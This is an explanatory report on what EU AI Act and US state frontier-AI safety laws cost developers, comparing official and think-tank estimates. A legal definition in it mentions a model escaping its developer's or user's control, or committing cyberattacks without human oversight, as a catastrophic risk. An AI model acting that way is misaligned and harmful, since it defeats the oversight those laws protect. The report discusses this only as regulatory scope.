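# What Frontier AI Testing and Safeguard Laws Cost Developers

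## What the laws require and what counts as a compliance cost

The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) impose safety duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a broad law that also governs uses such as AI in medical devices and hiring. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is far shorter and applies only to developers of very large models. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

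Both laws target severe harms but define them differently. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The EU's looser term, "systemic risk", covers significant effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread through the many products that depend on the model. A looser definition gives a company more to assess, which has some effect on its compliance costs.

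A compliance cost is whatever a company spends or forgoes to obey a law. This definition is awkward to apply here because the leading developers were already testing their models and publishing safety documents before either law required it.

### Which companies and models the laws cover

Both laws sort models chiefly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. According to the law firm Steptoe, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models in the EU, considers a model to be a general-purpose AI model if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The expensive duties apply only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can designate other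 models based on their capabilities.

California's compute threshold is ten times higher again. The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model that people can adapt to many tasks) trained using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

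A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train falls in the EU's most heavily regulated category but outside California's SB 53. Only the California definition depends on revenue. A start-up with a large enough training run and almost no sales would therefore be subject to all the EU duties for systemic-risk models, but exempt from most of SB 53's requirements and all of its civil penalties.

### The EU duties

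Every provider of a general-purpose model (a "provider" is, roughly, the company that puts the model on the EU market) has four pieces of writing to do. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the consolidated text on its AI Act service site, the provider must:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation, covering the training and testing process and the results of evaluation, for authorities to see on request;
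- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used in training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two obligations in Article 53, unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 53 requires providers to record their testing, but the requirement to test is in Article 55.

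*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks arising from the model's development, release or use. Providers must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists a duty to notify the Commission that the model exists.

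Article 55 does not attach a price or a quantity to these requirements. The "state of the art" changes, so tests that met the standard in 2025 may fall short in 2027. "Adequate" cybersecurity could mean a modest addition to a company's existing defences or a rebuilt data centre. Anyone estimating the cost of Article 55 first has to decide what a provider would do to meet it, and the Code of Practice is the usual guide.

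The Code is a voluntary document from 2025 that sets out one way to satisfy Articles 53 and 55. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes its three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers that sign. The transparency chapter provides a standard form for the required documentation, which covers, among other things, the model's architecture, datasets, energy use and compute. Signatories keep the form for at least ten years and have 14 days to answer requests from companies that build on the model. The copyright chapter governs how signatories collect training data from the web and handle complaints from rights holders.

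Most of the work comes from the safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk. A signatory first writes a safety framework that sets out how it will assess severe risks and what it will do when a risk crosses a threshold. In the framework, the company must define risk tiers, including at least one that none of its models has reached, forecast when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far, and specify who in the company is responsible for what. The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before launch. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days and review the framework at least once a year.

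While developing a model, the company runs lighter evaluations, such as automated ones, at set points. Before launch it goes through a full cycle: identify the risks, analyse them with evaluations and risk modelling, decide whether they are acceptable, and if they are not, add safeguards and start again. It submits a model report on this process before release and updates it as the risks change. After launch it monitors how people use the model and gives independent outside evaluators free access to its most advanced versions, including variants with few safety restrictions, unless equally safe models are already available to them. It reports serious incidents to tight deadlines, as short as two days for those that affect critical infrastructure. It keeps incident reports for at least five years and other risk management records for ten.

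A provider can decline to sign the Code, but Article 55 then requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". This might well take more lawyers' time than following the Code, since the company has to justify its own method as well as carry it out.

### When the EU rules apply, and what the 2026 amendment changed

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), an article on the news site The Next Web. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

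The AI Act's dates for general-purpose models did not change in 2026, although other parts of the Act were postponed. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delays the main rules for *high-risk AI systems*, a separate category that includes AI in certain regulated products, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It rewrites points (a) and (c) of Article 113, which sets the Act's start dates, and adds a point (d), but it does not change point (b), which contains the August 2025 date for general-purpose models. Estimates of the cost of the high-risk rules, and of the savings from delaying them, are therefore not direct evidence about frontier models.

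The amendment made minor changes affecting the Code of Practice. The Commission can no longer approve a code through a formal implementing act; it assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result. A recital, one of the law's opening explanatory paragraphs, notes that codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. Signing the Code makes a provider's position easier to defend, but the Commission could still find a signatory in breach of the Act.

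Staff time spent answering regulators' requests for information is a compliance cost, and nobody could have predicted its size from the statute. The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, December 2026). Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reports that the Commission followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic in November (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response.

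The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage determines the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A fine is a penalty for breaking the law, so it does not count as a compliance cost, although a company facing a fine that large will probably spend more on compliance to avoid it.

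### SB 53's duties

SB 53 relies on developers publishing information. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly called its approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047, an earlier frontier-model bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

The main requirement is that large frontier developers write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks from its own internal use of its models. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

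Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model or substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller developer's report gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A developer that already includes this information in a system card or model card, the technical document that commonly accompanies a release, meets the requirement.

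Every frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office may designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent reporting standards, and a developer could then comply with that instead. Large developers also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

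The whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or use contracts to prevent such reports, and must notify them of their rights. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least quarterly.

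A large developer that fails to publish or report as required, makes a materially false statement, or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

SB 53 does not itself require a developer to run any test. It requires a company to describe its approach to assessment in a framework and then follow it, whereas Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires evaluation. Outside review is also optional, because the framework must cover the company's approach to using third parties but the statute sets no minimum. A company's legal obligation to test therefore depends on what it promises. If its framework commits it to a biological-weapons evaluation before every release, skipping one is a violation, but if the framework is vague, little testing is compulsory. A developer can lower its legal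 exposure in California by promising less, as far as its critics and customers will tolerate, so each company partly sets its own cost of complying with SB 53.

New York and Illinois have laws similar to California's SB 53. New York's bill had already passed the legislature when SB 53 became law, and Davis Wright Tremaine described SB 53 as mirroring it. A developer can presumably reuse most of its California paperwork in the other two states, so the extra cost would come mainly from differences in deadlines and definitions.

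### Kinds of cost

*Gross cost* is all spending on an activity that the law requires, whether or not the law caused the spending. *Incremental cost* is the part the law caused:

incremental cost = spending with the law − what spending would have been without it

Nobody observes what a developer would have spent without the law, but estimates of incremental cost can depend heavily on that amount, as they do for cybersecurity. A developer has strong commercial reasons to protect its model weights, because a thief who copied them would have the product without paying to develop it. Gross cost includes all spending on that protection. Incremental cost includes only what the company added because of Article 55, and even its own finance department may struggle to say how much that was.

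One-off costs include drafting the first framework, building an incident-reporting process and setting up the whistleblower channel. Recurring costs include the annual review, the quarterly summaries to California and maintaining ten years of records. A first-year estimate includes both types, so it will overstate the cost of later years if the duties stay the same.

Some costs also apply per company and others per model. A framework, a copyright policy and a whistleblower channel cover the whole company, while evaluations, model reports and transparency reports are done for each model. Under SB 53, a developer that releases four frontier models in a year produces four transparency reports but reviews its framework once. Estimating a company's total from a per-model figure therefore requires counting its models, and the count is not obvious because a substantially modified version of an old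 model also needs a report.

Most published figures cover *direct spending* on salaries, computing time, contractors and lawyers. *Delay* is a separate cost. If a finished model that would earn $5 million a week in Europe is held back for two weeks while staff complete the model report, the developer postpones $10 million of sales. The loss in profit is smaller, because serving those customers would also have cost money and many of them will buy later. The delay is a compliance cost only if nothing else was holding up the release. The risk of delay is greater in the EU, where the Code calls for a full risk assessment and a report before launch. SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report on the day of release, so the statute creates no waiting period of its own.

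Finally, the laws cost the state money, which comes from taxpayers rather than developers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of the EU's evaluation unit at 36. In California, the Office of Emergency Services has to run the reporting system and, from 2027, publish a yearly summary of incidents. The Attorney General reports each year on whistleblower cases, and the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions.

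Governments can shift some of their own costs to companies by charging them. The Digital Omnibus lets the AI Office recover the full cost of its supervision and enforcement from an operator in cases of non-compliance. This power covers certain AI *systems*, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model, but not the models themselves. When an authority recovers its costs, an estimate that adds the state's budget to the company's costs counts the recovered money twice.

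### One developer, several figures

A hypothetical developer already spends $10 million a year testing its models and would do so without any law. A new law then requires it to test its models and document the tests. Its testing doesn't change, but the documentation costs $1 million in the first year.

The company's gross cost, which is everything it spends on activities the law requires, is $11 million. Its incremental cost, which is the spending the law added, is $1 million. Both figures can be accurate, and both tend to reach the public as "the cost" of the law. If the legislature repealed the law, the company would save only the incremental cost, at most $1 million a year, because it wants the test results anyway.

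The range widens if we also assume that $600,000 of the documentation cost is one-off set-up work and that the company releases four models a year.

| Way of counting | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Gross, whole company | $11 million | $10.4 million |
| Gross, per model | $2.75 million | $2.6 million |
| Incremental, whole company | $1 million | $400,000 |
| Incremental, per model | $250,000 | $100,000 |

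The highest figure in the table is 110 times the lowest, and every one of them describes the same company under the same law.

The incremental figure is not always the right one. A newcomer that has no testing programme and would otherwise have released its models untested might have to spend nearly the full $11 million to comply, and nearly all of that would be incremental. The established developer's baseline can also change. If competition would by now have pushed it to cut testing to $6 million, and only the law prevents the cut, its incremental cost is $5 million even though its testing budget has not changed. Past spending is a convenient proxy for what a developer would have spent without the law, but it becomes less reliable the longer the law has been in force.

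How much of the $10 million counts as gross cost also depends on the statute. Under the AI Act, most of it counts with little room for argument, at least where the tests concern systemic risks, because Article 55 requires evaluation. Under SB 53, it depends on what the developer's framework promises. The two laws also overlap, because a developer can write up one set of tests once and use the text for most of the EU model report and for the Californian summaries. Two studies that price the laws separately could each report $1 million of documentation, and a reader might add these up to $2 million. A developer that reuses its text would pay only a little more than $1 million for both sets of documents.

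## European official estimates and the gap for general-purpose models

The European Commission published cost estimates with its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. They cover high-risk AI systems, such as software that decides who gets into a university, but not the models those systems may run on. The figures still matter for frontier developers because the Commission reused them in 2025 and the nonprofit The Future Society drew on them for its own calculation about general-purpose models.

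The estimates appear in two easily confused documents. The detailed one is *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written by a team from the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The Commission then wrote its own impact assessment, the official case for the proposal, which used the study's numbers but omitted some. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, warned readers to treat the two as separate sources.

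### How the 2021 study priced a high-risk system

Renda and colleagues used the Standard Cost Model, a method that began in the Netherlands and that almost all EU governments now use to price red tape. The analyst splits a legal duty into small tasks, estimates the time for each, and multiplies:

cost of a duty = hours per task × hourly wage × number of times a year + purchases

The task times came from standard German government tables, which cover office activities such as correcting errors or holding an internal meeting and allow more time for harder ones. The hourly wage was €32, the EU average for the information and communication sector. The team priced five requirements that the Commission was then considering for high-risk AI:

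| Requirement | Staff hours | Cost of those hours | Part-time staff and purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | none | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | €3,627 | none | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

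The hours come to about nine weeks of one person's work. The other costs are mostly €12,800 a year for a fifth of a full-time post and €5,000 for outside security testing. The €5,000 is the study's closest equivalent to the red-teaming that Article 55 now requires. The team allowed for 30 hours of red-teaming at about €200 an hour and entered €5,000, although those figures multiply to €6,000. They also listed penetration testing, in which hired hackers try to break into a system, at €5,000 to €10,000, but the total is only large enough to include one €5,000 payment.

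These costs are for one "AI unit", a system that costs €170,000 to develop. The study took that figure from price guides on the websites of software and marketing firms. A system that costs €340,000 counts as two units, so its compliance cost is twice as high. The study therefore estimates that compliance adds about 17% to development cost. It calls this an annual cost, but its projection for the whole economy counts the cost only once per unit, in the year the unit is developed.

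Experts at the study's workshop objected that €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. The team kept the rate, reasoning that the objectors came from richer economies and that the EU average was a fair reference point. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, made the same objection, citing the salary premiums that AI developers and compliance staff earn. Doubling the wage to €64 for both part-time staff and hourly work raises the total from €29,277 to about €53,000. The study also leaves out the cost of outside lawyers and consultants, and it puts no monetary value on the wait for certification before a product can go on sale.

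The study gives several costs for documentation, each covering different work. Keeping documents and records, one of the five requirements, costs €4,390. Writing the technical file for an outside inspector costs another €4,800, or 150 hours at €32 an hour. The 150 hours is how long the same job takes for a laptop. An industry expert estimated that documentation for one product, including internal testing, costs a small or medium-sized maker of medical devices €10,000 to €30,000. The €29,277 total covers all five requirements, not just documentation, and is near the top of that range only by coincidence.

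The largest amounts in the study are for a quality-management system, the procedures and checks a company uses to control how it builds its products. A company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set it up and have one product assessed, and then €71,400 a year. Setting up the system accounts for €80,100 to €160,100 of the initial cost, and most of the rest goes on audits, an information-security system and the product's paperwork. The yearly cost includes €62,400 for one full-time employee at the same €32 an hour. A company that already has a quality system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it and have one product assessed.

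These quality-management figures rest largely on interviews with one health-software specialist, Koen Cobbaert of Philips, who described a firm of 100 employees launching a medical device. Six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey thought his numbers were the most realistic. That is weak evidence for a figure so widely repeated, though a medical-device firm is a reasonable model for the kind of company the high-risk rules cover.

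### What the Commission kept

The Commission's impact assessment puts the cost at €6,000 to €7,000 per system by 2025, less than a quarter of the study's figure. The Commission assigned the cost of human oversight to the companies that use a system instead of the supplier. It counted robustness and accuracy costs only for suppliers that neglect normal practice, since the others already have to make sure their product works. That left €10,780, which the Commission rounded to €10,000 and then cut by about a third to exclude other work that companies would do without the law.

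The Commission also left out the cost of building a quality-management system. Its staff argued that most companies making AI systems already had one and that including the cost would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). The impact assessment mentions only the cost of auditing that system, at €1,000 to €2,000 a day for the first audit, and of an outside inspector's review of each product's paperwork, at €3,000 to €7,500. The study's €29,277 is therefore close to a gross cost, while the Commission was trying to estimate an incremental one.

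To estimate the cost to the whole economy, the Commission started from a forecast of up to €65 billion of AI investment in the EU in 2025. Compliance would cost about €3 billion if the law covered all of that investment. The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk, so it estimated the cost at €100 million to €500 million, plus around €100 million for verification.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal Commission panel, reviews impact assessments before publication. Its opinion on a draft of this one, *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, was negative. Axel Voss attributes the rejection to the high compliance costs the Board foresaw, especially for small companies and start-ups.

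### The €31 billion projection

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the pro-industry American think tank ITIF, published a far larger estimate. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) projected that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. According to the press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the yearly cost would reach €10.9 billion by 2025, and a small or medium-sized firm could pay up to €400,000 for a high-risk system.

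The study's authors answered in September, in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). They thought that Mueller had probably multiplied their 17% by the higher forecast of all AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025. The arithmetic supports them, because the study's yearly totals on that forecast add up to €31.3 billion. CEPS objected that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study took to be 10% of the total, and that companies would do part of the work anyway. The study's yearly figures allow a reader to test each objection:

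| Share of AI that the law covers | Total for 2021–25, all compliance work | Total after deducting work done anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |
| 35% | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |

The share of AI that counts as high-risk accounts for nearly all of the difference. Lowering it from 100% to 10% cuts the cost by a factor of ten, while deducting the work that companies do anyway cuts it by less than a quarter. Using the study's lower market forecast also has a larger effect than that deduction, reducing the €31.3 billion to €13.6 billion.

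The 35% in the table comes from Mueller, who told the news site Tech Monitor that the sectors the Act treats as high-risk make up as much as 35% of the European economy. He called the Commission's 10% arbitrary, and he had a point, since Renda and colleagues themselves wrote that the actual proportion was unknown. But 35% gives €11 billion, not €31 billion, and it is almost certainly too high because the Act covers particular uses within a sector, not the whole sector. In education, for example, it covers software that assesses students or determines admission, but not software that draws up timetables.

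Mueller also asked why the law was necessary if companies already did much of what it required. A Commission spokesperson replied that protecting safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' goodwill. That is a fair answer about companies that would otherwise do too little, but Mueller still identified a real trade-off, since the law costs a company less if it already does more of what is required, but then also changes less.

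CEPS's objection to the €400,000 figure was weaker. It said that its own numbers were different and that Mueller had probably just added the highest set-up cost to the annual cost. But the study also adds the two, and gives €401,450 as the upper first-year cost for a firm of 100 employees with no quality system. Mueller's error was in the firm's size. His report described a small business with up to 50 employees, and the study's upper figure for a firm of 50 is €319,000.

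Events have not settled the dispute, because the high-risk rules did not apply in any of the five years that both sides were projecting.

### The missing price for general-purpose models

Neither 2021 document estimates the cost of the duties in Articles 53 and 55, because the Parliament and the member states added the rules for general-purpose models in later negotiations. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Digital Omnibus proposal that November, has a section on the costs of the AI Act but does not estimate the cost of these duties either. It explains that the 2021 assessment did not cover another late addition, the duty to give staff enough AI training, because lawmakers had added it themselves. The same explanation fits the general-purpose rules, although the Commission does not offer it for them.

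The study's method would have left out these duties in any case. Renda and colleagues assumed that the law would apply only to products sold outright to end users, and that it would cover work further up the supply chain once that work reached the market inside such a product. This excluded the companies that Articles 53 and 55 regulate, which train models for others to build on.

The 2021 figures do not scale up well. Suppose a developer spends €170 million on a model, a thousand times the cost of the study's reference system. If compliance costs a fixed amount per system, the developer pays €29,277, which includes about 30 hours of red-teaming. If compliance costs a fixed share of development spending, as the study assumed, the developer pays €29.3 million, which implies a thousand times as many hours of paperwork. Neither is a believable estimate for Article 55, whose main cost depends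 on how much testing counts as state of the art. The EU pays for some model evaluations itself, but those contracts do not show what developers spend.

### The savings estimate of November 2025

The same working document, SWD(2025) 836, estimates that the proposed changes to the AI Act would save about €297 million to €433 million a year:

| Proposed change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
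| Companies no longer have a duty to ensure staff AI literacy | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| High-risk rules wait until technical standards are ready | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| The AI Office takes over supervision of some systems from national authorities | 62 fewer staff × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Mid-sized companies get simpler documentation rules | 1,250 companies × 25% of €8,000 | €2.5 million |
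| Providers no longer register systems that are exempt from the high-risk rules | 1,485 companies × 2.5 hours × €40 | €148,500 |

None of these savings comes from the duties of general-purpose model providers. The closest is the €3.7 million from the change in supervision of AI systems built on general-purpose models, but that saving goes to governments. The European Commission also wanted to let providers of general-purpose models process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. This might save developers some legal work, but the Commission did not estimate how much because it said it had no reliable evidence for pricing measures outside its main list.

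AI literacy accounts for between half and three-quarters of the total, and the Commission's estimate of €1,000 per company is mostly judgement. The Commission surveyed signatories of the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for companies preparing for the Act, and 36% of respondents expected the literacy duty to cost them between nothing and €10,000 a year. The Commission chose a figure near the bottom of that range because large companies were over-represented in the survey and many companies would train their staff anyway. If the true average is €500, the saving on literacy would be half the Commission's estimate.

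The 34% comes from the same survey. Without technical standards, 20% of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 27% expected 20% to 50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure. Using the midpoint of each range, 80% for the top group, and no increase for those who gave no figure produces an average of 34%. Averaging only those who gave a figure produces about 57%, which would raise the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. The published percentages could come from as few as 15 respondents, so neither average is very reliable.

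The Commission applied that percentage to the 2021 estimate of €100 million to €500 million for compliance plus €100 million for verification. The 2025 savings figures therefore depend on the €32 wage, the €170,000 system and the guess that 5% to 15% of AI is high-risk. They also apply to the November 2025 proposal, not the law that entered into force in July 2026.

### A German figure in the wrong place

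Because there is no official cost estimate for the general-purpose duties, writers sometimes cite an estimate for something else. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, a 2025 article on the Code of Practice for general-purpose models from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the Code's only remark on cost is that managing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". It then cites a 2024 estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office that compliance for a high-risk system would cost roughly $600,000 to get started and another $100,000 a year.

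The article labels the $600,000 figure as one for a high-risk system, but the figure comes straight after an account of what the Code requires for models with systemic risk, so a reader could easily mistake it for the cost of following the Code. The duties for high-risk systems have little in common with those in Article 55 for models with systemic risk. The maker of a high-risk recruitment tool, for instance, has to show that the tool treats applicants fairly and that a person can overrule it.

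The article gives no hours, wages or list of tasks behind the German figure, so a reader cannot adjust it for a frontier developer. It also does not explain why the figure is well above the €330,050 that Renda and colleagues gave as their upper set-up cost. A model with systemic risk probably needs much more testing than a typical high-risk system, which would make $600,000 too low as a gross cost. As an incremental cost it could be too high, at least for a developer that already runs the tests and publishes the results.

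## American official estimates: state budgets and staff hours

California's legislators had two fiscal analyses of SB 53 before they passed it. Both cover the state's own costs, and neither gives a figure for what developers would pay. The closest American counterpart to the European estimates is a 2024 estimate by the US Department of Commerce of the staff hours a reporting rule for advanced AI models would take. That rule never took effect. The only estimate of hours for New York's frontier-model law comes from a think-tank analyst, who got it by asking chatbots.

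### What California expected to spend

The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 20 August 2025, counts only the public money the bill would require, because the committee's job is to work out whether the state can afford it. At the time, the bill made the Attorney General, who heads the state's Department of Justice, responsible for receiving and reviewing incident reports. The department expected to need $1.1 million in the 2025–26 fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. It told the committee that it could not absorb the cost.

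Legislators then moved the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The California Assembly's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood on 5 September, has a different set of figures:

| State body | August 2025 analysis | September 2025 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | $1.1 million, then $2 million a year | unknown; at least the low hundreds of thousands if it hires staff |
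| Office of Emergency Services | not listed | possibly the low millions a year, plus set-up costs |
| Department of Technology | not listed | possibly hundreds of thousands a year |
| Government Operations Agency (CalCompute) | $2.5 million in total | $2.5 million in total |

CalCompute, the public computing cluster planned under SB 53, is unrelated to developers' safety duties, so its cost doesn't belong in the total for the bill's safety rules. Both analyses also list unknown costs for the Labor Commissioner and the courts, where an hour of courtroom time costs about $1,000.

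The agencies' budget requests came in early 2026 and differ a good deal from the September figures. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for 5 March lists two positions and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services, well below the September estimate of "the low millions". The Department of Justice requested eight positions, with $2.2 million in 2026–27 and $2.1 million a year afterwards, almost exactly what it had wanted in August, before responsibility for incident reports moved to another agency. According to the Governor's administration, the earlier analysis left out the Office's costs because of the late amendments, so the September figure was presumably the analysts' own guess. The committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for 28 May recommended approving both requests unchanged, and the California Assembly Budget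 Committee's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* also approved them.

Together the two requests come to about $2.8 million for 2026–27 and ten positions. These figures are a poor guide to the burden on developers. Eight of the positions are in the Department of Justice, which enforces the law, and companies that comply create little enforcement work. Only two are for the office that receives the paperwork, which suggests that the state expects little of it.

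### Amendments that made SB 53 cheaper to obey

Legislators rewrote much of the bill between the two analyses, and most of the changes reduced what developers would have to do.

The August version required every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2030 to check that it was following its own safety protocol. Legislators chose 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53*. The September version dropped the audits. Of all the deletions, this one probably saved developers the most money, because a company can write its own framework and reports but has to pay someone else for an audit.

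The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million. A company with $300 million in revenue would have had the full set of duties under the August text, but has only the lighter duties of a smaller developer under the final law. Another amendment added a duty. The September text required a short transparency report from smaller developers, which had no duties under the August text.

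Several smaller changes also saved work. Developers no longer have to publish their assessments of risks from internal use. They send the state confidential summaries instead. Some types of incident now count only if they cause actual harm, so developers should have fewer to report. Contractors lost the whistleblower protections they had in the August text. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

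Neither analysis estimates how much these changes saved developers. Any private estimate based on the summer 2025 text includes the cost of annual audits that California never imposed.

### The fees in New York and Illinois

California pays for its oversight out of general taxation. New York and Illinois send the bill to the developers.

The final text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless the developer has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The Department of Financial Services charges large developers "in pro rata shares" for all of these costs, direct and indirect. The text sets no amount or cap, and it does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue,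 on the number of models or only on the number of companies. A developer that fails to file the statement, or to correct false information in it, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. One that fails to pay its share can be made to pay what it owes. These rules apply from 1 January 2027.

Illinois has a similar fee, starting on the same date. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), which compares the three state laws, describes the Illinois fee as a pro rata share of the state's administration costs and gives no amount. Its table wrongly marks New York as having no such fee.

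California's budget gives a rough idea of how large the fee might be. If five large developers split the $618,000 for the Office of Emergency Services equally, each would pay about $124,000 a year. If they also covered the Department of Justice's $2.1 million, each would pay about $544,000. With ten developers, the shares would be half as large. New York's costs could well be higher, because its new office can write regulations and add reporting requirements. The entire fee is an incremental cost.

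California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York mainly adds a disclosure statement, which covers details such as ownership and contact information, and a shorter deadline for incident reports (72 hours instead of 15 days).

Illinois also imposes a more expensive requirement, an annual independent audit. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an auditor each year to check their compliance with the state's framework rules. They must also publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report. The law covers any frontier model that operates even partly within Illinois, so a large developer with customers there must pay for annual audits two years earlier than California's August text would have required.

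### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

Federal agencies usually express the cost of a reporting duty in burden hours, the staff time they expect it to take. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule under President Biden's executive order on AI. The rule would have required companies with models or computing clusters above certain technical thresholds to notify the bureau every quarter and answer its follow-up questions within 30 days. The threshold for models was 10^26 operations, the same as in SB 53.

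The bureau estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year across "between zero and 15" companies. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Will Rinehart (2025), an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, divided 5,000 by 15 to get 333 hours per company. Because he used the largest number of companies in the range, 333 is the lowest average that fits the bureau's total. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours.

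Spread over four quarterly reports, 333 hours is about two weeks of one person's work per report. That seems plausible for gathering information a company already has, but it would be far too little if the company had to run new tests.

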